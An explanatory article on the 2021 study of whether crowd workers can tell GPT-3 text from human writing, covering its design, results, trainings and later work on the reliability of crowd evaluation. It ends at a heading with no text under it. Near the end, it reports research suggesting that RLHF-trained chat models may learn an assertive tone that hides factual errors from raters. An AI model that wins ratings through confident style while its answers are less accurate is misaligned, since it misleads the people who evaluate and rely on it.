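# All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold: the 2021 study of whether crowd workers can tell GPT-3 text from human writing

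## What did the study test, and how was it set up?

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked workers on an online task marketplace to judge whether short English texts were written by a person or a machine. When the machine text came from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, the workers were right 49.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best of three brief trainings raised this to 55%.

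Elizabeth Clark, Tal August, Sofia Serrano, Nikita Haduong, Suchin Gururangan and Noah A. Smith wrote the paper at the University of Washington, and Smith was also at the Allen Institute for AI. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the August 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on language and computing. Its title plays on "gold standard", the phrase researchers usually use to describe human evaluation of text-writing systems. Human evaluation means asking people to rate, compare or classify a system's output, and the study tested this method as much as it tested the machines.

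### Human evaluation and Mechanical Turk

Generated summaries and stories have no single correct version for software to check them against. Two good summaries of one article may share few words. Researchers still use automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how far the output overlaps with a reference text that a person wrote. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) found such metrics in 80% of the empirical papers on text generation at two 2018 conferences. It also listed longstanding complaints about them: a correct but unexpected wording can get a low score, the score doesn't show what went wrong, and several studies had found that scores do not track human readers' judgments. Van der Lee and colleagues accepted metrics for day-to-day development because they are cheap and repeatable, but wrote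 that for overall quality "human evaluation remains the gold standard".

Most human evaluation is intrinsic, meaning that people rate qualities of the text itself, such as fluency or naturalness. The alternative is to test whether a system does its job in actual use, which takes more time and money. Van der Lee and colleagues found only three papers (3%) that had done this, compared with nearly a quarter in an earlier survey of work from 2005 to 2014. Asking whether a text seems human is also an intrinsic evaluation, and it descends from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

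Papers often used few evaluators, with a median of four in the 2018 papers that gave a number. Yet van der Lee and colleagues cited statistical advice that most designs need at least 100 participants, and pointed out that crowdsourcing had made such numbers feasible, at least for widely spoken languages. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a 2022 survey of evaluation practice, cites a count in which 39% of papers used one to five evaluators, but notes that large crowdsourced samples were becoming more common.

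The crowd usually came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Clients posted small jobs, called "Human Intelligence Tasks" or HITs, and anyone with a worker account could take them. Jobs typically cost a few cents each, and Amazon counted more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Clients paid only after accepting the work, and they could refuse payment without any oversight, recalls Krista Pawloski, who began working on the platform in 2008, in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. She also cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Workers therefore had good reason to be quick and to protect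 their acceptance rate, the share of their past jobs that clients had approved.

In one earlier text-rating study, *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) paid MTurk workers one dollar per batch of 25 sentences to score how typical each one was, from 0 to 5. Workers had to be in the United States, with an approval rate above 95% and more than 50 approved jobs, and the researchers did little other screening. Clark and colleagues deliberately followed this general pattern because they wanted to know what researchers could learn about the newest models from current practice.

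### GPT-2, GPT-3 and OpenAI's news test

Those models were GPT-2 and GPT-3, both from the AI company OpenAI. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text from everything before it, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's construction as much the same as GPT-2's, but with a larger model, more data and longer training. At that scale, GPT-3 was better able to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no retraining. Both models simply continued the text they were given and were not chatbots.

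The same paper contains the immediate precedent for the 2021 study. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com and had models of eight sizes write an article for each, given three earlier news articles as examples. The machine articles averaged about 200 words and the real ones 215. About 80 people in the United States judged each model. Every participant saw 25 articles, about half of them real, and rated each on a five-option scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The accuracy figure excludes the "I don't know" answers.

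Brown and colleagues also included a control, a small model that they had deliberately made worse by giving it no context and extra randomness. Participants' accuracy was about 86% on the quiz with the control's articles, 76% for the smallest regular model, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model, and about 52% for the full GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%). Accuracy on GPT-3 was again 52% in a follow-up with articles of around 500 words. A different group of people judged each model, but all the groups came from the same source and took the same kind of quiz. Because the control's group did so well, careless clicking probably doesn't explain the 52% that another group scored on GPT-3.

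That test covered only news, though, and the reported results do not explain why people answered as they did. Positly, a service that keeps a list of high-performing MTurk workers, recruited the participants, who each received $12 for an estimated hour of work. Clark and colleagues recruited workers directly from MTurk, used three kinds of text, and asked them to explain every judgment in writing. To their knowledge, nobody had yet examined human evaluations of GPT-3 across several domains.

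### The texts

The study used stories, local news and recipes, three domains that give a writer very different amounts of freedom. In each domain, the researchers collected 50 texts written by people and generated 50 with each model, for a total of 450 texts.

The stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of fiction that Reddit users had posted in reply to prompts. Clark and colleagues selected all 255 that began "Once upon a time" and drew 50 at random. The models received the same four words to continue. Nobody had filtered the Reddit stories for quality, which made them the roughest of the human texts. That can make the task harder, because evaluators who expect people to write well will sometimes mistake a clumsy human story for a machine's.

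For news, the researchers gathered 2,111 recent articles from 15 American local newspapers, each from a different state, and removed those that were under 100 words, not local, or about the coronavirus pandemic. They drew 50 articles as the human texts and another 50 for prompts, which consisted of a headline and first sentence. Recent local stories were a sensible choice because they were unlikely to appear in the models' training data, so the models probably could not copy them. The models still had some trouble with the format and sometimes started a new headline in the middle of an article.

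The recipes came from RecipeNLG, a set of more than 2.2 million recipes from the web. Again, 50 were used as the human texts and 50 others supplied the prompts, each a title and a list of ingredients. A recipe has to use the listed ingredients and produce the dish in the title, so its content is largely predictable.

The human and machine news articles in this study were about different events, and the recipes were for different dishes, so only random selection evened out differences in subject. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, each headline appeared with its real article in one version of the quiz and with a machine-written article in the other.

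Clark and colleagues generated all the machine text the same way. Each prompt began with three complete human-written samples from the domain, called "priming texts" and separated by a marker, followed by the opening that the model had to continue. All texts in a domain used the same three samples. The researchers kept GPT-3's default temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. At temperature 1, the model picks words in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. At 0.7, it raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, so a word twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable. This makes the prose safer and more conventional. They used the same setup for GPT-2, though they acknowledge that people did not typically use it this way, because they wanted the two models to differ only in quality. That is reasonable, but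 it means the results may not show GPT-2 at its best.

The researchers did little to clean up the texts. If a generated story overlapped with a priming text by more than 80%, they discarded it and generated another, which happened nine times with GPT-2 and twice with GPT-3. They used only texts of at least 100 words and cut each one at the end of the next sentence after it reached 100 words. Evaluators therefore read passages about half as long as OpenAI's shorter news articles and could not see faults that would appear only later in a text.

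### The evaluators and their task

Each evaluator worked in one of six settings, each pairing one domain with one model. Clark and colleagues recruited 130 people per setting, the number they calculated they would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had in mind. Each person judged five texts, some written by humans and some by the assigned model. In total, 780 people made 3,900 judgments, an average of six or seven per text within each setting.

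These evaluators were untrained, meaning they got only the basic instructions, with no examples or feedback. They were told that a person or a computer algorithm had written each excerpt, that some excerpts would stop abruptly, and that the opening words in bold were always human-written and did not count. They were not told what share of the texts came from a machine. They rated each text on a four-point scale from earlier work by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues: "definitely human-written", "possibly human-written", "possibly machine-generated" or "definitely machine-generated".

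The rating scale had no "I don't know" option. If evaluators rated a text "definitely human-written", the study then asked them, "Why did you select this rating?" It asked everyone else, including those who had just called the text possibly human, "What would you change to make it seem more human-like?" Answers to the second question show evaluators' reasons only indirectly, since the question is about how to change the text.

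Workers had to be in the United States, have an acceptance rate above 95% and have completed more than 1,000 jobs. Clark and colleagues paid them US$1.25 for the task, based on an estimated rate of US$10 an hour. That implies seven and a half minutes for the whole task, or a minute and a half to read each passage, judge it and write the comment. The pay of 25 cents a text was much higher than the four cents Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang paid for each sentence rating, though each text also took more work.

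The researchers discarded a worker's answers if the explanations copied the task text, contradicted the ratings, ignored the instructions, or were too short or vague to interpret. Across this experiment and the later one on training, they rejected 445 participants (18.6%). The 780 are those who remained after this screening. The researchers judged the quality of the explanations, not the accuracy of the answers, so the screening did not directly select for good or bad detectors. It did remove the most careless workers, and it was the main safeguard against them because the study had no deliberately bad control model like OpenAI's, only GPT-2 as the nearest equivalent.

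### How the answers became scores

For most of the analysis, Clark and colleagues reduced the four answers to two, human or machine, and used the "definitely" answers separately to measure confidence. Accuracy is the share of judgments that were correct. A text was equally likely to be human or machine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, which is the chance level. Over the 1,950 judgments from all the GPT-3 settings, guessing would give an accuracy between about 48% and 52% nineteen times in twenty. For a single domain, with 650 judgments, the range is roughly 46% to 54%.

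Accuracy alone can hide a great deal. Someone who answers "human" every time scores 50%, and so does someone who answers "machine" every time. Two further numbers separate them. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of machine texts that evaluators correctly call machine-generated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that they wrongly call machine-generated. With equal numbers of both kinds of text,

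accuracy = ½ × (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate).

The first person's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0%, the second person's are both 100%, and neither can tell the texts apart. Someone who can tell them apart has a higher hit rate than false-alarm rate.

Clark and colleagues report the hit rate (recall), precision, which is the share of "machine" answers that were right, and F1, a kind of average of the two. They don't report the false-alarm rate, but it can be calculated from these figures. For example, if evaluators saw equal numbers of human and machine texts, caught 60% of the machine texts, and were right in three quarters of their "machine" answers, they raised one false alarm for every three hits. The false-alarm rate would be 20% and the accuracy 70%.

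The last measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which quantifies agreement between evaluators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the few 2018 papers that reported agreement, van der Lee and colleagues found values mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, on a mixture of such measures. Alpha doesn't measure accuracy, so evaluators who all mistake the same machine-written story for human writing still count as agreeing perfectly about it.

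## What did the evaluators get right and wrong, and did training help?

### Results without training

The workers who read GPT-2 texts were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for those who read GPT-3 texts. GPT-2 was still hard to spot, but Clark and colleagues found that accuracy was clearly above chance (p < 0.0001, meaning that guessing would give a result this far from 50% less than once in 10,000 tries). They found no difference from chance for GPT-3 (p = 0.93). With 1,950 judgments, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a true accuracy of 55%.

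Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% with GPT-2 to 48% with GPT-3. The effect size was 0.57 in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) The 48% is well within the range that guessing produces, so it doesn't show that people did worse than chance. Accuracy fell from 57% to 51% for news and from 55% to 50% for recipes. Recipes were the hardest domain even with GPT-2, where the 55% was not significantly above chance, perhaps because a list of ingredients gives a model few chances to make mistakes.

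Evaluators mistook GPT-3 text for human writing more often than the reverse. Nearly two thirds of their answers in the GPT-3 settings were "human", although half the texts were machine-written. They correctly identified only 34% to 37% of the GPT-3 texts, depending on the domain, compared with 40% to 56% of the GPT-2 texts. They recognized most of the human texts as human, but judged about the same share of the GPT-3 texts to be human too. Clark and colleagues put this down to low expectations of machines. Some evaluators may also have assumed that few of the texts were machine-written, which would have made "human" a sensible answer when in doubt.

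Evaluators who judged GPT-3 text were in effect guessing, yet they were about as confident as those who judged GPT-2 text, who had some success. They chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine for 50% of their answers, compared with 51% for GPT-2.

Agreement among evaluators was very low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.10 for GPT-2 and between 0.00 and 0.05 for GPT-3. Two people who read the same GPT-3 story agreed about as often as they would have by chance, so the evaluators had not simply all been fooled by the same convincing texts. Taking a majority vote among more evaluators for each text would probably not have helped.

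### The reasons evaluators gave

To find out what people were looking at, the researchers randomly sampled 150 written explanations from the GPT-3 settings, 50 from each domain and one per person. Two of the researchers labeled each comment, sometimes with several labels. Of these labels, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, style or level of detail; 25% concerned content, which included repetition, factual accuracy, consistency and common sense; and 28% concerned what machines can or cannot do. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 of the 150 comments, and style or tone in 24.

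Form was not a reliable way to tell the texts apart, because GPT-3 writes fluently and picks up the style of its sample texts, while the Reddit authors made many mistakes. The evaluators may have focused on form partly because they were asked how to make a text more human-like, which invites copy-editing.

Evaluators often drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, citing formality, clarity, and spelling and grammar errors as evidence of both human and machine authorship. One person thought that the many facts in an article made it seem machine-generated, while another took the details in a sports report as proof of a human writer. Both good and bad punctuation could make a text seem human. One evaluator credited a text to a person because it lacked an Oxford comma ("A computer would know better"), and another did so because the grammar and punctuation were correct ("No bot could write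 this").

Many comments were based on assumptions about what software can do. "I don't believe AI can interview people yet," wrote one evaluator about a text that quoted someone. That was a fair point about interviews, but a language model can invent a quotation. Another evaluator read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and thought a machine wouldn't understand such a personal detail. Clark and colleagues suspect this kind of reasoning contributed to the low accuracy. The comments alone can't show this, because people may guess first and find a reason afterwards.

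A small pilot study before the main experiments found a similar pattern. In it, 22 MTurk workers and 11 graduate students in natural language processing judged stories by people, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The most accurate evaluators tended to mention features such as repetition and were less likely to mention style. The MTurk workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often than the students, who were more likely to mention repetition, factual accuracy and common sense. Because the pilot had only 33 people and no published accuracy figures for the two groups, it is useful mainly as a source of the idea that workers might do better if they were told what to look for.

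### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues tested that idea with 1,170 new workers, 130 for each combination of training and domain, who made 5,850 judgments. They kept the same GPT-3 and human texts and the same rules for recruiting and excluding people, and changed only the material before the task.

The Instructions training gave evaluators a short list of advice. They were to watch for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements, but not to rely on grammar and spelling, because people make mistakes too, or on style, because current systems imitate it fairly well. This training involved no extra work, so the pay stayed at $1.25 and evaluators could ignore it more easily than the other kinds of training.

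In the Examples training, evaluators did three practice rounds of the real task, each followed by the right answer and a short explanation. Each domain had its own practice texts. One was a machine-written story about a man "in a place that was not a place at all", who sits, thinks, and finds he cannot speak or move. The explanation given was that the story was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere. The pay was $1.75.

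The Comparison training used the same practice passages but paired each with a second passage that had the same opening. A person wrote one and the machine wrote the other, and the evaluator had to pick out the machine's. Evaluators had to read three more passages, so the pay rose to $2.25. At the study's rate of $10 an hour, the Examples training added about three minutes to the task and the Comparison training about six.

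The researchers also tried a fourth training, in which workers rewrote machine text to make it more human-like, but abandoned it. Fewer than 30% of workers stayed with it, and the researchers had to reject more than half of the submissions.

The table shows the results for GPT-3. Accuracy is the published overall figure, and the other columns are averages over the three domains. The false-alarm rates are approximate and were calculated from the published tables using a method described below.

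| Training | Accuracy | "Human" answers | "Definitely" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 49% | 39% | 35% |
| Examples | 55% | 56% | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Comparison | 53% | 52% | 53% | 50% | 45% |

Only the Examples training was significantly better than no training. After the Comparison training, which showed human and GPT-3 text side by side, evaluators correctly identified just as much GPT-3 text but mistook more human text for machine writing. The Instructions training gave the highest accuracy of any training on news, at 56%, but accuracy on recipes stayed at 50%.

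After the Examples training, evaluators answered "definitely" 65% of the time instead of 50%, but their accuracy rose only about five points. Agreement among evaluators stayed low under every type of training. The highest alpha was 0.11, for stories after the Instructions training, where accuracy was exactly 50%.

In another 150 comments, written by evaluators who had done the Examples training, 50% of the labels were for content, up from 24.6%. Form fell from 47.1% to 32.5%, and machine capabilities from 28.3% to 17.5%. Content was a better place to look, because GPT-3's faults were more often there than in the grammar. But the practice explanations had pointed to faults such as repetition, so some evaluators may have learned to name such faults without getting much better at seeing them.

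### A gain overall, but in no single domain

The Examples training raised accuracy significantly across all domains combined (p < 0.003 after adjustment for the number of trainings compared, d = 0.25), but the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

The explanation is mostly sample size. The overall test compares 390 trained people with 390 untrained ones, while a test within one domain compares 130 with 130. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) defines a test's power as the probability that it will detect a real effect. In the paper's example, 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A test would find that preference significant more than 80% of the time with a sample of 100 people, but only about 30% of the time with a sample of 25.

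Because they were running many tests within domains, Clark and colleagues also required p < 0.00333 for each, a fifteenth of the usual 0.05. If the training had the same effect in every domain, d = 0.25, the standard formula implies that a test with 130 people per group would meet that threshold only about 18% of the time. All three tests would miss it together more than half the time. The three non-significant results are therefore no evidence that the training failed.

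The actual gains were 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. With 650 judgments per setting, the margin of error is about 4 points for each accuracy figure and 5 to 6 points for the difference between two figures. These margins are calculated as if the judgments were independent, which they were not. Card and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters and between items can make an experiment look more powerful than it is, so the real margins may be wider.

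The study doesn't establish that training helped more with stories than with news, because the two gains differ by 6.7 points and the margin of error on that difference is almost 8. The blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* has a simple example of how this can happen. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which chance could easily produce. If training did help more with stories, Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have helped people get over the idea that machines can't be creative.

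### Better judgment or more suspicion?

The higher hit rate could mean that the evaluators were better at telling machine text from human text, or only that they were more willing to say "machine". A rough calculation from the published tables can indicate which.

Untrained evaluators correctly identified 36% of the machine stories and answered "machine" 37.85% of the time overall. Given 500 machine stories and 500 human stories, they would label about 379 "machine", of which 180 would be GPT-3's and 199 would be written by people. They were therefore slightly more likely to give that label to a human story than to one of GPT-3's. After the Examples training, evaluators identified 53% of the machine stories and answered "machine" 46.3% of the time, which works out to 265 machine stories and 198 human ones. They caught 85 more machine stories without mislabeling more human ones, so they had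 become better at telling the two apart.

For news, by the same calculation, evaluators labeled 185 machine articles and 160 human ones as machine-written before training, and 225 and 195 after it. They correctly identified 40 more machine articles but also mislabeled 35 more human ones, so they had mainly become more likely to say "machine".

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, puts numbers on this distinction. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, uses these formulas:

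d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures discrimination and is 0 for someone who cannot tell human and machine text apart. c is the threshold for saying "machine", so a positive c means a tendency to answer "human". The next table applies the formulas to the approximate counts for the Examples training, with the untrained figure first in each cell.

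| Domain | Machine texts flagged, of 500 | Human texts flagged, of 500 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 180 → 265 | 199 → 198 | −0.10 → 0.34 | 0.31 → 0.09 |
| News | 185 → 225 | 160 → 195 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| Recipes | 170 → 255 | 169 → 193 | 0.01 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.13 |

The threshold fell by a similar amount in all three domains, while discrimination improved for stories and recipes but hardly changed for news. In the image study, training raised the analysts' d′ by 0.36, about as much as the gains for stories and recipes here, but their threshold did not change significantly. Discrimination was still weak after the Examples training, with a d′ of 0.34, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 57%.

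These figures are approximate because they treat each group as a single evaluator and assume that exactly half the judgments concerned machine texts. The published numbers for untrained news readers are also slightly inconsistent, since the calculation gives an accuracy of 52.5% but the table lists 51%. Each hit or false-alarm rate is based on only about 325 judgments, so its margin of error is more than 5 percentage points. The contrast between stories and news describes these evaluators' answers reasonably well, but it might not appear in another sample.

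### What the design could not separate

Workers who can't tell two texts apart get the same score as workers who don't read closely. Those who judged GPT-2 scored above chance under the same conditions, so they must have made some effort, but a quick skim may be enough to notice GPT-2's cruder faults. The study reports no reading times, and it offered no bonus for correct answers, which might have shown how well the same people could do if they tried harder. Practice rounds with feedback can teach people what to look for, but they can also make people read more carefully, so the gain from the Examples training is ambiguous too. The untrained group had also done its work in an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to training.

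The short texts may also have hidden some of GPT-3's faults. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2020), Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues found that people got better at detection as excerpts grew longer, though passages of several sentences still fooled expert raters more than 30% of the time. Clark and colleagues did not vary the length, so they couldn't measure how much it affected people's ability to detect GPT-3 text.

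The trainings were also short. Evaluators had only three practice texts, very few for learning what is typical of a model, and then judged only five more. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) later used a design closer to sustained practice in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. They showed pairs of texts to 254 Czech speakers and gave one group the right answer after every pair.

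## What did it mean for using people to judge language models?

Researchers who ask people whether a text seems human usually use the answers to judge how well a model writes. Clark and colleagues argued that quick crowd evaluations were no longer reliable for this purpose. Their workers had mostly judged form, while GPT-3's faults were more often in the content. People have to read carefully to find faults in content, but crowd workers are paid a fixed amount for each small job, which rewards speed. A rating of "humanlike" from such workers is therefore evidence that a text reads smoothly, but not that it is accurate or makes sense.

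Asking separate questions about grammar, coherence and so on may not solve the problem. Clark and colleagues cited earlier studies in which ratings of different qualities rose and fell together, possibly because evaluators confused one quality with another. They noted that researchers who give crowd workers human-written text often train them extensively and check their work, while researchers who evaluate machine text usually don't. They suspected that researchers who skip these steps assume anyone fluent in the language can do the job.

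### Identifying an author is not the same as judging quality

This argument goes further than the experiment, in which nobody rated quality. A good judge of writing could still fail to tell whether a person or GPT-3 wrote a text. If a clumsy Reddit story and a GPT-3 story are equally dull, rating both accurately doesn't help tell them apart. Someone else might recognize a machine-written article from a stray headline in the middle without judging its quality. The evaluators' 49.9% accuracy is therefore compatible with good judgment of quality. Their comments are better evidence for the paper's argument, but many of those comments were responses to a question that invited copy-editing.

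Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested quality ratings directly. They took 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, the Reddit collection that Clark and colleagues also used. They paired each prompt with a human story and one from a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on such stories. Three MTurk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had approval rates above 90% and at least 1,000 approved jobs.

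In one set of experiments, each worker saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories. In another, workers rated a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. Three English teachers also rated all the stories. They rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, and did not know that a machine had written the second set. The table gives the average rating for human stories first and GPT-2 stories second. The ranges come from repeating the human-story experiment with different workers on three days.

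| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2 stories rated them about as highly as other workers rated human stories, even though GPT-2 often strayed from the prompt. When workers could compare GPT-2 stories with human ones, they rated GPT-2 about three quarters of a point lower on relevance. Karpinska and colleagues think people adjust their scale to what they have been reading, so workers who see only incoherent stories become more generous. Grammar scores hardly differed in any condition, which fits the view that grammar was no longer informative.

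This result supports the worry about quality ratings more directly than the detection results do, and it concerns a weaker model than GPT-3. It also suggests that the task's design is part of the problem, since similar workers noticed the difference once they had something to compare.

Many workers also read too quickly. Karpinska and colleagues estimated the real working times from the gaps between submissions, because Amazon's figures were too high for workers who accepted several jobs at once. For one worker, Amazon recorded an average of 360 seconds per story, but the real average was 22. The researchers then removed the ratings of everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, which eliminated 42% of the ratings on average and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. The teachers took about 70 seconds for a human story and 87 for a GPT-2 story. Requiring a 99% approval rate and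 10,000 approved jobs hardly helped, as 35% of the ratings still failed the time test.

The teachers' profession may not be the only reason they did better. Each teacher rated 400 stories, while most workers rated one or two, and the teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. Three more teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, also rated the human stories higher on everything but grammar. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on MTurk, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 through Upwork, so crowd workers were not much cheaper.

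The researchers' survey of 45 papers that had used MTurk to evaluate stories, puns and other open-ended text suggests that such problems would be hard to find in published work. Thirty-two papers did not report what qualifications the workers needed, and 35 did not report their pay. Most of the papers that evaluated a model's output did not let workers compare it with human writing.

### What the authors recommended

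If researchers had to use small crowd tasks, Clark and colleagues advised them to train evaluators with examples and ask evaluators to explain their decisions. Explanations can reveal that people are judging something other than what the researchers intended. The team also suggested that researchers might have more success working long-term with qualified, well-trained evaluators or using services that screen workers, such as the one OpenAI had used.

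The case for training with examples is modest, because the training improved detection only a little and the study did not test whether it improved ratings of quality. The teachers needed 10 to 20 stories, which suggests that three practice texts are too few.

They also urged researchers to publish the instructions and training they gave evaluators. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, which Clark co-wrote, a survey of published evaluations found that researchers had not reported the exact wording of 65% of 478 quality questions. Without the wording, nobody can check whether a question steered people toward an answer or whether two studies of "fluency" measured the same thing.

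Most broadly, they recommended moving away from standalone ratings of a text and toward testing whether it is useful. In some of the alternatives they listed, people write stories with a model's help. In another, the Real or Fake Text game, players look for the point where a machine takes over from a human writer. The clearest example of judging usefulness was *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), which Clark also co-wrote.

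For that test, the researchers collected 200 recent requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as relationships and legal problems. MTurk workers saw each request with the highest-scoring Reddit reply and a model's reply, and chose the more helpful one without knowing which was which. They then said what was wrong with the other reply. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

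Workers preferred GPT-3's advice to the top Reddit reply only 4% of the time. T5, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on 600,000 pieces of advice, won 14.5% of the time. Copying the top reply to the most similar old request did as well as GPT-3. The second-best human reply won 41% of the time, so the top reply was a demanding standard, but GPT-3 still did far worse than an ordinary good answer. Workers rated 10% of GPT-3's replies dangerous.

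MTurk workers could therefore find GPT-3 text clearly inferior, although those in the 2021 study could not tell it from human writing. Asking about helpfulness instead of authorship may explain some of the difference, but Zellers and colleagues also gave workers a qualification exam, paid them at least $15 an hour and let them compare replies side by side. The task was also harder for GPT-3, because the requests were too long to include sample replies in its prompt. The test cost about $400 per model. Even so, it did not fully measure usefulness, since the workers were guessing what would help a stranger and nobody checked whether the advice worked.

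### Can better methods rescue crowd evaluation?

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, responded more directly to the result of *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Noah Smith was an author of both papers. Dou and colleagues had MTurk workers highlight, classify and explain each problem in a paragraph of news, rather than judge the text as a whole. Their system, Scarecrow, has ten categories, including redundancy, self-contradiction, bad math and violations of common sense. Two cover obstacles for the reader, such as technical jargon, that are not really errors. Workers did not know whether a person or a model had written the paragraph.

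The workers marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs. With the same generation settings for every model, GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than GPT-2 and was less often incoherent, but human writers did better than GPT-3 on all three. GPT-3 was no better than the best smaller models at staying on the subject. The workers in the 2021 study seldom mentioned such differences in content.

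The method required far more effort than a quick judgment. Each worker received $40 for a training and qualification task and had to score at least 90 out of 100. Workers then earned $3.50 for each paragraph they annotated, compared with 25 cents per text in the 2021 study. Ten workers read every paragraph because Dou and colleagues found that the problems one person marked were usually real, but that each person missed many others. A single worker's marks for redundancy matched those of the other nine with 88% precision but covered only 35% of what they had found. The annotations alone cost $35 per paragraph, or roughly $46,000 for the whole collection.

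The gap between GPT-3 and human writing also depended on how GPT-3 chose its words. When it always chose the most probable next word, with a penalty for words it had already used, workers marked as few errors in its paragraphs as in human ones. The study shows that trained workers can find differences that untrained workers miss, but some GPT-3 texts may contain none.

A cheaper approach is to search for the few workers who are already good. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues, again including Clark, tested 200 experienced MTurk workers on evaluating summaries. Only 26 passed, and 12 of those completed a longer task meant to check their stamina. The search cost $514, or about $43 per successful worker.

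Eight of the 12 then finished a new task, judging how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 ordinary workers. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the eight workers' scores with expert judgments on 50 questions, the correlation was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could have been fairly strong in either direction. The workers may have agreed with one another because they shared an interpretation of the task that the experts did not. Researchers who choose workers for their agreement therefore still need to check their answers.

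### Confident answers from chat models

Chat models made the problem more important because developers use human ratings to train them as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the chat model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters reward a superficial quality, the chat model can learn to produce more of it.

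Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for such a quality in the tone of answers. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, another crowdsourcing site. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and a different group checked it for specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

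The researchers next used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They checked a sample of answers for errors themselves and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Carelessness does not explain this well, because in an earlier part of the study, more than 97% of deliberately mismatched answers had received lower ratings than the answers beside them. People can pay attention and still mistake confidence for accuracy, much as the 2021 evaluators took good grammar as a sign of human writing.

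Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that a confident tone caused the higher scores. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker still, and Hosking and colleagues called it preliminary. They found that Meta's Llama 2, which had undergone RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differed in other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

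### Are model judges better?

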